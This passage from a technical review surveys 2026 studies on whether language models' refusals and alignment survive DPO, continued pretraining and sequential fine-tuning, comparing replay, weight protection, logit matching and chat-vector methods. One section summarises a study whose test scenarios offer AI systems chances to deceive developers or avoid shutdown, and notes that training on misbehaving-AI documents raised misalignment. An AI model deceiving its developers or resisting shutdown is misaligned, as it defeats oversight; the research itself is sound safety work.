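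A partial check could use a model the team has already released, Aurora-M instruct, which is the same base model tuned on SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, without the safety set. If it were nearly as safe as the red-teamed model, general instruction data would be the more likely cause. If it were much less safe, the safety set would be a stronger candidate, but the result would not settle the question because the two models' training differs in many other ways. Nakamura and colleagues give no safety scores for Aurora-M instruct.

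The first stage already contained instruction data, yet the team still expected harmful responses from the resulting model and wrote part of the safety set to correct them. Generic instructions were evidently not enough, which makes it more likely that the safety set helped. But the second stage had better instructions and more conversations, so its general data may have improved safety more than the first stage's did.

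Training of the red-teamed model ended with the second stage. The team measured the model's safety immediately afterwards and did not train it on another domain or language, so Aurora-M provides no evidence on how long safety added this way would last.

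## Whether safety text seen late in pretraining survives later tuning

Developers who start from a base model usually follow continued pretraining with instruction tuning and often DPO. Safety text is of little use if its effect disappears in those stages. Four studies from 2026 tested how long the effects of such early training last. All four began with models that had not yet been aligned, so their results, like Aurora-M's, can't show whether replay preserves the refusals of a finished chat model.

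### Refusals lost during DPO

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of one model on different text, gave them all the same later tuning, and counted how many refusals each copy lost. The model was an early version of OLMo 2 1B that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each copy then trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% as many, from a single source. One copy trained on educational web pages and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

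Every copy then had the same instruction tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which teach refusals. Next came DPO on 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI judge scores responses. These comparisons reward helpfulness, so any loss of refusals is a side effect. Lu and colleagues call this loss DPO erosion. If R is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, then

DPO erosion = R(after instruction tuning) − R(after DPO)

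The protection from safety text is the web model's erosion minus the safety model's. Comparing erosion instead of final refusal rates keeps a model from looking durable just because it refused more to begin with. The safety model started slightly lower, refusing 88.2% of harmful prompts after instruction tuning, against 89.5% for the web model.

The table gives erosion in percentage points, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

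| Test | Erosion after web text | Erosion after safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 0.2 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 ± 1.5 | 27.8 ± 0.6 | 5.2 ± 1.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 ± 1.2 | 35.7 ± 0.6 | 16.2 ± 1.2 |
| Average | 32.2 ± 0.8 | 24.0 ± 0.1 | 8.2 ± 0.9 |

The safety model lost fewer refusals than the web model on every test, but it still lost more than a quarter of those it had, while the web model lost just over a third. About two thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts. Results varied little between runs, but the runs repeated only the instruction tuning, DPO and evaluation, so the spread doesn't include any variation from the 500-million-token stage.

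A program counted a response as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. This method can miscount a response that apologises and then complies. Lu and colleagues checked it against WildGuard, a model that classifies responses by their meaning, and the two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of responses.

### Overlap, repetition and the choice of text

The safety text draws partly on the same source as BeaverTails, so the model might have seen some of the test prompts during training. Lu and colleagues found that 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts overlapped with the safety text, 185 of them exactly. Only 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of 200 XSTest prompts overlapped. The researchers removed the overlapping prompts before calculating the figures in the table.

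The safety corpus contains 219 million tokens, so training on 500 million tokens took about 2.3 passes. To check whether repetition caused the effect, Lu and colleagues trained another copy on a single pass. Its erosion was 7.9 points on AdvBench, 30.1 on BeaverTails and 35.3 on XSTest. In the same rerun, the full 500 million tokens gave 7.2, 28.0 and 35.7, and web text gave 11.8, 35.3 and 51.2. One pass therefore gave most of the protection, although the BeaverTails figure varied by 3.2 points between runs.

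The copy of the model trained without the extra 500 million tokens had the largest drop in refusal rate, 37.8 points on average. Training on ordinary web text made the drop 5.6 points smaller, and using safety text instead made it another 8.2 points smaller.

Lu and colleagues also tried four other kinds of text. Mathematical web pages and web text chosen with a different filter gave no protection. Discussion of how AI models should behave gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. This fits the finding of Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues that refusals that come with an explanation last longer than stock refusals.

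Synthetic textbooks make the result harder to interpret. They protected refusals only weakly on AdvBench, but the textbook model's average refusal rate after DPO was statistically indistinguishable from the safety model's. Some of the benefit may therefore come from clear explanatory writing on any subject.

The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used it to train the web and safety models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web model and only 6.1 in the safety model. In Pythia 1B, a model from another family, DPO reduced refusal by 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. When they replaced UltraFeedback with a smaller set of human votes, DPO removed fewer refusals and the average protection shrank to 2.3 points.

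### What the protection costs and when it fades

The safety model also kept more refusals of requests that it should have answered. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe and borderline prompts that often trigger refusals, it retained 13.5 points more refusal than the web model, compared with only 3.1 points more on AdvBench in the same check. WildGuard ratings showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' responses were. The safety text seems to have done more to preserve a general tendency to refuse than an ability to recognise harm. In Pythia, however, over-refusal was the same after either kind of text. The safety text reduced general ability only slightly, by an average of 0.9 points over four tests.

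Lu and colleagues then trained two copies of the model on safety text and filtered web text, 500 million tokens of each, in opposite orders. Erosion was 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest when the safety text came last. When the web text came last, it was 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7, no better than with web text alone. If 500 million tokens of ordinary text can cancel the benefit, safety text at the start of a long run of continued pretraining on domain text will probably do little for later alignment.

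Protection also shrank when the starting model had trained for longer. The same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection (before removing overlapping prompts) after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the ratio of safety text to earlier training text, which falls from about 1% to 0.0125%. A second test supports this. When training restarted from the 49-billion-token model, 50 million tokens of safety text gave clear protection but 5 million gave almost none. However, the 4-trillion-token model also had less room to improve, since its web version still refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts after DPO.

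If the relative amount of safety text is what matters, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of it to reach 1%, more than 180 times the size of the corpus in this study. In that case, a few hundred million tokens would be unlikely to have the effect shown in the table for developers who start from a fully trained open model.

### Text about AI conduct in the last billion tokens

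*Alignment Pretraining* reports a large effect from a similarly small amount of late text, but that text described how an AI should conduct itself and was not refusal data. The researchers generated news articles, research papers, stories and other documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, such as having a chance to deceive their developers or avoid being shut down. Each document describes the system choosing the aligned action and explains why it rejected the alternative.

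The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The researchers compared three ways of adding the AI documents:

- **Throughout:** about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, spread over both stages.
- **Last 9%:** 500 million tokens, spread over the 50-billion-token stage.
- **Last 1%:** the same 500 million tokens in an extra stage after the other two, mixed with 500 million tokens replayed from the previous stage.

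The paper calls the extra stage the final 1% of training, although 1 billion tokens out of 551 billion is closer to 0.2%. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning and DPO, which included ordinary safety data.

The test presents a scenario and two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

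| AI documents | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Last 9% | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Last 1% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Adding safety text late in pretraining had the largest immediate effect, but instruction tuning and DPO then undid part of it. The researchers suggest that the safety data used in tuning was a poor match for the test because it covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not deception or power-seeking by an AI.

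Even so, the last-1% model scored close to the model that had seen 11 times as many AI documents throughout training. The gap between 13.2% and 15.2% is too small to rank them, because the researchers trained each model only once. The last-9% model did worse with the same 500 million tokens, perhaps because those tokens were spread among about 100 times as much other text.

The researchers had written the documents around the test scenarios, so they also tested the models on 1,503 questions for which they had generated no documents. After post-training, the misalignment rate on these questions was 29.2% with no AI documents, 9.6% with documents throughout and 12.6% with documents in the last 1%. The effect extended to new questions, at least in the same format.

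Late text could also make the models worse. When the researchers used documents about misbehaving AI systems in the last 1%, the misalignment rate on the main questions was 73.5% before post-training and 45.7% after it. The extra billion tokens of training are therefore unlikely to have caused the improvement in the aligned version. However, that version's MMLU accuracy fell from 53% to 47%.

The researchers tested durability by training finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Misalignment rates stayed roughly the same, but so did those of models that had seen no aligned documents, so the documents don't explain the stability. But after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, even the model with aligned documents throughout became broadly misaligned. None of these tests measured refusals.

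### The case for earlier exposure

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* that a model keeps a skill longer if it is first trained on the relevant data during pretraining. They pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, trained them on a target dataset of music text or instructions, and then fine-tuned them on different data, such as chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included up to one full pass of the target dataset.

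In the music experiments, early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music immediately after the target stage. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models with early exposure had a lower loss on music than those without it. Lu and colleagues also found differences between models that appeared only after the last stage.

Early exposure also helped when the total amount of music data stayed the same. Moving some of that data from the target stage into pretraining gave the best result after later training on chemistry, although keeping it all in the target stage gave the best immediate result.

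Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer linear network. Suppose the target skill could use a feature that general text never activates. The explanation then runs as follows:

1. Pretraining on general text alone leaves this feature at zero. The update to each layer depends on the feature's strength in the other layer, so later training on the target data can't start it growing.
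2. The model must therefore learn the skill by changing features that other tasks also use. Later fine-tuning overwrites those changes.
3. If a fraction α of the pretraining data comes from the target, and the feature has strength β in the target task, its effective strength in pretraining is αβ. Above a certain threshold, the model learns the feature.
4. Later fine-tuning on data that doesn't activate the feature leaves it unchanged, so part of the skill survives.

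The last step depends on an assumption about the later data. Harmless fine-tuning might leave unchanged a feature for recognising harmful requests, but the proof does not show this and the experiments did not test it. Real networks are also nonlinear.

Some supporting evidence comes from a larger model. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B on chemistry and checked which of its original instruction examples it forgot. Examples already familiar to the base model were forgotten about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones that the instruction-tuned model had learned equally well. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not control what the base model had seen.

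They also tested whether general replay and dropout during the target stage help beyond early exposure. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which discourages it from relying too heavily on any one part. In the 135-million-parameter models, replay at 1% and dropout each improved the trade-off between keeping the target skill and learning the new one.

In the 1-billion-parameter models, dropout still helped, but replay at 1% or 10% gave almost no benefit beyond that of early exposure. Replay helped preserve performance on general text, and combining it with dropout gave the best trade-off between the target skill and the new one. Kotha and Liang had also found that replay matters less when a model has already seen much of the target data.

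Early exposure helped less consistently with instructions than with music. With FLAN as the target data, it did not noticeably improve this trade-off in the larger model. It did help with the Tülu 3 instruction data, which includes chat and safety examples. But Feng and colleagues measured average loss over the whole mixture, which can't show whether refusals survived. They also did not test DPO or reinforcement learning as the last stage.

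In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured harmful responses directly. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when they added safety data. This data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations with refusals and, for some models, tags marking harmful content. They added it at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, the model saw only text rated safe. Another model saw only safe text throughout.

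With ordinary text generation, introducing safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the lowest attack success rates, both before and after instruction tuning. Training on safe text alone gave the highest rate among the base models. After further tuning on harmless school mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best.

The results changed with SafeBeam, a generation method that works on ten possible continuations at once and discards those most likely to lead to a harm tag. Including safety data from the start then worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. The exception was prompts with optimised attack strings, which models resisted better if they first saw safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Feng and colleagues cite this study as showing that earlier safety data works better, but the study's February 2026 version only partly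 supports that.

An earlier start also gave a model more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more data did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter too. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a middle start could also do best if there were an ideal amount of safety data.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about timing

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define early and late. Feng and colleagues use late to mean holding the target data back until pretraining is over. Lu and colleagues add their late safety text before instruction tuning, so it would count as early exposure under Feng and colleagues' definition. Both studies found that data seen before the main tuning stage can make a skill more durable.

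Of the experiments on safety text, only the order test by Lu and colleagues gave a model the text early and then withheld it for a whole stage before instruction tuning. They found that the benefit disappeared, and nothing in the other studies contradicts this. Sam and colleagues varied only when safety data began, and kept it in the mix afterwards. The *Alignment Pretraining* models given documents throughout also saw them until the end of base training.

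It is less clear whether starting early as well as finishing late helps. The small gap between the last-1% model and the model with documents throughout suggests that any benefit is limited. Sam and colleagues' results with ordinary generation also suggest this, but their SafeBeam results suggest the opposite.

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Sam and colleagues got different results from the same models when they changed how they generated text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, late insertion was clearly best before post-training but not after it. Feng and colleagues measured only average loss, which can hide changes in refusals.

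The results on how much text is needed are harder to reconcile. In *Alignment Pretraining*, 500 million tokens of AI documents, about 0.09% of base training, had a lasting effect. At about the same share, Lu and colleagues could no longer measure protection reliably when they started from the 504-billion-token model. *Alignment Pretraining* tested choices between two written actions, which may be easier to influence than the free-text refusals Lu and colleagues tested. Its peak learning rate was also about three times as high, which could have made the late text more effective. No experiment has separated these explanations.

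For a developer adapting a base model, the evidence favours keeping safety text in the mix until the end of the domain run, immediately before instruction tuning. A chat model, however, has already learned to refuse before it sees the domain text. Lu and colleagues saw the benefit disappear when training followed a similar order, although their model had seen only safety text at that point and had not yet learned to refuse as an assistant. Replay might prevent this loss by including safety examples throughout the domain run.

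## Refusal data replayed while a model learns new domains

A developer who starts from a finished chat model wants replay to protect the model's existing refusals. The closest controlled tests of this use fine-tuning on domain tasks, not long runs on raw text. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026), which appeared in October 2026, still uses this setup, with 5,000 examples per task. Results across these tests conflict on whether simply mixing in safety data works.

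### Several domains in a row

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medical exam questions, then legal tasks, then programming. Training in each domain used LoRA and made three passes over 5,000 examples. An extended test added finance and science.

The safety score is the average of the share of harmful HarmBench requests the model refuses, its TruthfulQA score, and its score on BBQ, a test of social bias. The table shows this score after each domain. In the replay runs, examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made up 10% of each domain's training set.

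| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% replay | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Plain LoRA lost 47.8 points over the first three domains. Refusals make up only a third of the score, so losing all of them would lower it by at most 33.3 points. At least 14.5 points of the drop must therefore come from truthfulness or bias. Replay prevented about a third of the loss after one domain and 44% after three, but the score still fell by 6 to 9 points with each new domain.

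SafeAnchor, the paper's own method, protects the weights that matter most for safety and uses replay only as a backup:

1. Take 500 BeaverTails examples and compute the gradient g_x of the log probability of each response. Average these into a Fisher information matrix, F = (1/N) Σ g_x g_xᵀ, which shows the directions of weight change that most affect the responses.
2. In each layer, keep the directions that account for 90% of the total. About eight are enough.
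3. During domain training, remove most of each update that lies along these directions. If g is the domain gradient and the columns of V are the protected directions, training uses g − (1 − α)VVᵀg. The factor α is close to 0 in the layers most important for safety, which blocks nearly all movement along V, and larger elsewhere.
4. Add a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the 500 examples close to those it made before the current domain.
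5. After each domain, test the model on 200 HarmBench prompts. If its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of the original rate, train for 200 steps on a mixture of the safety examples and the current domain's data.
6. Recompute the protected directions and merge them with the old ones before the next domain.

Most of the benefit came from step 3. Blocking all movement along the protected directions raised the final score from 43.6 to 79.6, and letting some layers move more freely raised it to 82.4. The KL penalty added 1.3 points, and the replay in step 5 added 1.5. Replay ran after only 3 of the 15 domain stages across the five repeated runs. SafeAnchor's result is therefore good evidence for protecting weights but weak evidence for replay.

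The average score on the domain tests was 62.7 with plain LoRA, 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 60.9 with 10% replay, so SafeAnchor and replay lowered it only slightly. Results for Mistral 7B Instruct followed the same pattern.

There is reason to treat the exact safety figures with caution. The starting score of 91.4 is an average of three results, which requires a TruthfulQA score of at least 74.2, but Li and Lee measured 44.6 for the same model. A different scoring method may explain the gap, but readers can't check because Guo and colleagues don't report the three results separately. They also don't measure over-refusal.

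### Replay data written by the model itself

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, get around the lack of published safety data by having the chat model write a substitute, much as Marek and colleagues did for pretraining text. The method has four stages:

1. Extraction: a prompt template asks the model for requests on chosen safety topics. The researchers then give the model each request and record its response.
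2. Filtering: they remove requests that a language model finds unusually predictable or unpredictable, near-duplicates, and requests that have drifted off the topic.
3. Revision: a safety classifier flags unsafe responses, typically fewer than 10% of the total. The researchers replace these with safe responses and call the corrected examples "difficult".
4. Mixing: the safety data makes up 10% of the fine-tuning examples. Half of it is difficult examples, if there are enough, and half is requests that the model already handled safely.

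In one study, researchers fine-tuned four chat models on mathematics, common-sense and medical tasks and measured the share of harmful responses on four safety datasets. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average share was 6.28% without safety data and 0.58% with it.

Almost all of this improvement came from replacing the model's unsafe responses. With the model's raw requests and responses, the harmful share was 5.91%. Filtering the requests left it at 5.99%, discarding the unsafe responses lowered it to 4.99%, and replacing them lowered it to 0.58%. Replaying Llama 3's existing behaviour therefore did little for its safety compared with teaching it to refuse requests it had previously complied with.

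Adding the safety data also made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning, so the method is partly a new round of safety training. On WildJailbreak, one of the four safety datasets, Llama 3 responded harmfully to 10.5% of requests before any fine-tuning. Training on school mathematics alone raised this to 22.88%, but adding the safety data brought it below 1%.

Some of the new refusals may be unwelcome. In one example, Llama 3 had agreed to describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel. Fang and colleagues treat this as a failure that needs correcting, but a novelist would probably disagree. The paper's main tests measure harmful responses and task accuracy, but not how often the finished model refuses reasonable requests.

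Task accuracy usually fell by less than 1 point. The clearest exceptions were Mistral's scores, which dropped from 82.4% to 73.1% on a common-sense test and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions.

### Why one study found mixing insufficient and another found it effective

Both studies used 10% safety data, so the ratio can't explain their different results. The number of domains explains part of the difference, since losses accumulated across domains in the SafeAnchor experiments. But replay had already fallen well short there after the first domain, with a loss of 8.9 points.

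The source of the data is a better explanation. Fang and colleagues also tried BeaverTails and Aegis, another publicly available safety dataset, at the same 10% ratio. The table gives the average share of harmful responses after fine-tuning.

| Safety data | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
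| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Self-generated and revised | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe. The original safety data was available only for OLMo 2, where it gave 0.60%, about the same as the self-generated data. That comparison is weak because fine-tuning had barely harmed OLMo 2.

It is unclear why BeaverTails helped in one study and hurt in the other. Training on a dataset may bring a model's safety closer to that of the dataset's responses. Mediocre responses would then make a safe model less safe but could still help a badly damaged one, such as Llama 2, which had lost more than half its safety score with plain LoRA. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different safety measures and may have selected different BeaverTails examples.

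### Which examples to use, and how many

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found the same problem with BeaverTails at a much lower ratio. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct separately on each of seven tasks, starting from the original model each time, and added one safety example per 100 task examples, or 70 to 100 per run. The average attack success rate was 20.24% without safety data and 7.50% with randomly chosen Aegis examples. Randomly chosen BeaverTails examples raised it to 59.23%.

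Some BeaverTails responses are unsuitable for safety training. When a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, one supposedly safe response engages with the request and describes a friend who enjoys eating bugs. The original Llama 3 refused the same request, so training on this example would teach the model to be less careful.

DataRx is a way of selecting examples that correct the model's existing weaknesses. The researchers first average the model's internal activations over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, which gives one reference point for each. If h is the activation for a request and response, its refusal score in a layer is

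s = cos(h, refusal average) − cos(h, harmful average)

where cos measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. They average s over all the layers, once with the dataset's response and once with the model's own response to the same request. The examples with the largest gain in refusal score go into the training mix. With this selection, Llama 3's attack success rate was 13.70% for BeaverTails and 4.31% for Aegis.

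In a separate test, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave every harmful request the same one-sentence refusal and varied only the requests. In all three models they tested, training on requests the model had answered harmfully lowered the attack success rate more than training on requests it had already refused. This agrees with the revision result in GR-SAP, and here the wording of the refusals can't explain the difference.

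Adding more safety data sometimes made models less safe. Safety got worse when the researchers increased the share of random BeaverTails examples. A small amount of Aegis greatly reduced harmful responses, but larger amounts sometimes increased them again. Fang and colleagues saw a similar reversal with their own data. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3 responded harmfully to 0.86% of WildJailbreak requests with 10% safety data, and to 8.07% as the share approached 30%.

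Neither group establishes why. Two suggested explanations are that a large amount of added data blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, and that the model overfits to the limited range of risks the examples cover. In GR-SAP, difficult examples could also run short at high ratios, so that easy ones fill more of the mix.

In the DataRx experiments, models with lower attack success rates generally also refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

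### Learning refusals or matching the original model

Replay can use the same safety examples in two ways. It can train the model to produce a supplied refusal, or it can keep the model's predictions close to those of the original. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two with the loss

L = L_task + β L_responses + α L_match

where L_responses is the usual next-token loss on the supplied responses. L_match is the average squared difference between the logits of the original model and those of the model in training. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four combinations.

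The researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on Python code, German news summaries and science questions, one after another. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 training examples, so safety data made up 9.1% of the total. The safety examples included 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests paired with helpful responses.

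The next table gives results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. It shows attack success rate on HarmBench, then over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama 3: attack success | Llama 3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8%, 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8%, 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8%, 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5%, 11.1% |
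| Supplied responses | 1.0% | 28.0%, 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9%, 77.2% |
| Matching | 46.7% | 7.9%, 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5%, 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3%, 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5%, 72.3% |

Matching kept Llama 3's attack success rate and over-refusal close to their original values, while training on the tasks alone made it answer far more harmful requests. But matching also preserves a model's existing faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama 3 still refused about three quarters of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard.

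Training on the supplied responses nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it made both models refuse about a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts. Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so they did not reflect these refusals.

The strength of this effect is surprising because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused. By the reasoning behind DataRx, such examples should teach the model little. The loss weighting may explain the effect. The researchers averaged the task loss and the replay loss separately, so any safety examples in a batch together counted as much as all its task data. Like the λ of 10 that Marek and colleagues used, this gives replay much more weight than its share of the examples.

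The balance of harmful and harmless requests in the safety data also matters. In two task orders with Mistral, using both kinds of replay, the researchers switched from 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests to 250 of each. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in the first order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the second, while the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. They did not vary the total number of safety examples, so their study can't show the best replay ratio.

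Without replay, Llama 3's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across all six task orders, and it was highest when science questions came last. When the model trained on those questions first, they raised the rate only from 5.8% to 10.4%. With both kinds of replay, the final rate stayed between 0.8% and 2.1% in every order.

The researchers also looked for the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They removed it from Llama 3 and counted how many refusals of harmful requests disappeared. The share was 71% after matching, about the same as in the original model, but only 6% after training on supplied responses. The model trained on supplied responses may have learned a new way to refuse instead of preserving the old one, although the researchers caution that another direction or layer could still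 account for its refusals.

*Unforgotten Safety* compared matching with other methods from continual learning, the study of how models learn new tasks without losing old ones. The researchers aligned base models themselves before fine-tuning them, so they could replay the actual safety data. They tested six methods:

- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights most important for safety.
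- Learning without forgetting keeps the model's internal activations on the new task's data close to those of the aligned model. It needs no stored safety examples.
- A-GEM computes the gradient on stored safety examples and compares it with the new task's gradient. If their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the task update.
- Dark experience replay is the matching method in the table above, and uses stored safety examples with the aligned model's logits.
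- Refresh learning replays safety examples but adds a small step that makes the model forget less important information before each update.
- MagMax combines the weight changes from safety training and task training afterwards, keeping the larger change for each weight.

All six methods gave lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning, and dark experience replay gave the best balance of safety and task performance. It also performed best when the new data contained some harmful examples. This suggests that it is better to use safety data to keep the model's outputs from changing than to use it only to block conflicting updates, as A-GEM does.

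Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that dark experience replay also raised over-refusal in that study compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But in their own experiments, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests and many of its refusals of harmful ones. A method that preserves the original behaviour will therefore refuse more harmless requests than the fine-tuned model, so the original chat model is the fairer comparison.

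### From fine-tuning to long runs on raw text

If SafeAnchor's examples averaged 300 tokens, its training would total about 4.5 million tokens per domain over three passes. Li and Lee's run on Chinese text used more than 200 times as many tokens, but it made only 250 weight updates, compared with about 940 per domain in SafeAnchor, because continued pretraining uses much larger batches. Fine-tuning results may therefore be of some use for understanding short runs on raw text, but they are a poorer guide to a run like Aurora-M's, which made 104,000 updates.

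The amount of safety data needed is a practical obstacle. At 200 tokens per example, filling 10% of a billion-token run would take 500,000 examples. A model can generate that many, but GR-SAP depends on difficult examples. If half the examples are difficult and fewer than 10% of the generated responses are unsafe, the developer would need more than 2.5 million requests to find the 250,000 difficult ones.

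The developer could replay fewer tokens by averaging the replay loss separately and giving it a fixed weight. Even 5,000 examples, or 0.1% of the tokens, could then still affect training. But the table above shows how much over-refusal this weighting can produce, and heavier use of the same examples brings back the risk of memorised stock refusals. Matching the original model's logits looks safer on both counts, at least for a model whose refusals are already satisfactory.

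The effect of the missing chat format is harder to assess. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried rewriting the safety examples in the style of each fine-tuning task. With Aegis, this lowered the average attack success rate from 7.50% to 6.07% for Llama 3, from 13.77% to 9.59% for Qwen 2.5 and from 37.77% to 30.14% for Mistral. So safety data seems to work better when it resembles the new data. This is hard to apply to raw documents, because refusals need the chat format that users will make requests in. But the difference in format might also help the model keep its behaviour in conversation separate from what it learns about documents. None of these experiments tests whether the difference helps or hurts.

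SafeAnchor, DataRx and the factorial study also trained only LoRA adapters, whereas continued pretraining usually changes every weight. This difference may matter less for replay than for SafeAnchor's projection. In one attention matrix of Llama 2 7B, LoRA trains 131,072 weights and full training trains 16.8 million, so storing the protected directions would take 128 times as much memory with full training. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a simpler form of weight protection, column freezing, which worked when training on raw text. Neither they nor the fine-tuning studies tested refusal replay with raw-text training.

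Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included German summaries in their training but tested safety only in English, so their results can't show whether replayed English refusals carry over to a newly learned language.

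## Restoring alignment afterwards in Llama 2 and Llama 3

A developer can also train on the domain text without replay and repair the model afterwards (realignment). One way is to fine-tune the model again on instructions and refusals. Another is to continue pretraining the base model and then add the chat vector (chat weights minus base weights), which requires no further training. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on Llama 2 and measured unsafe responses. Jindal and colleagues tried the chat vector on Llama 3 and measured instruction following.

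### How the weight sum works

The new model's weights are

θ_new = θ_continued + (θ_chat − θ_base)

where each θ is the full list of a model's weights. Suppose a model had only three.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Chat | 1.0 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Chat vector | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Base after continued pretraining | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 2.4 | −0.7 |

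Here, domain training and chat training mostly changed different weights. The sum keeps all of the domain change in the first weight and all of the chat change in the second. Only the third weight is a compromise between the two.

If continued pretraining had instead moved the base model to (1.1, 1.4, −0.2), the sum would be (1.1, 1.8, −0.5). The second weight would be below its base value and the third would be back at its base value, so the domain training would have cancelled the chat model's changes. The sum should fail in cases like this one, where the two changes point in opposite directions.

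The method can also fail without a direct clash, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. Raising the second weight by 0.4 helped when the first was 1.0, but it may not help when the first is 1.5. The risk should grow as continued pretraining moves the model further, so we expect the method to work better after a short run on familiar text than after a very long run in a new language.

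The same sum can be written as θ_chat + (θ_continued − θ_base), the chat model plus the weight changes from training the base model on the domain text. This is close to training the chat model on that text directly, except that the base model has no trained refusals, so its weight changes can't include unlearning them.

*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu et al., 2025) tries to explain why such sums work by comparing the weight changes that different kinds of later training made to Llama models. When the training data had little in common, the changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity near zero. The changes behind the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 chat models, which share training data, were much more alike. The paper suggests that different kinds of knowledge occupy separate directions, so adding one does not overwrite another. This is weak support, because two unrelated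 directions among billions of weights are nearly always close to perpendicular, and perpendicular changes can still interfere with each other in a nonlinear network.

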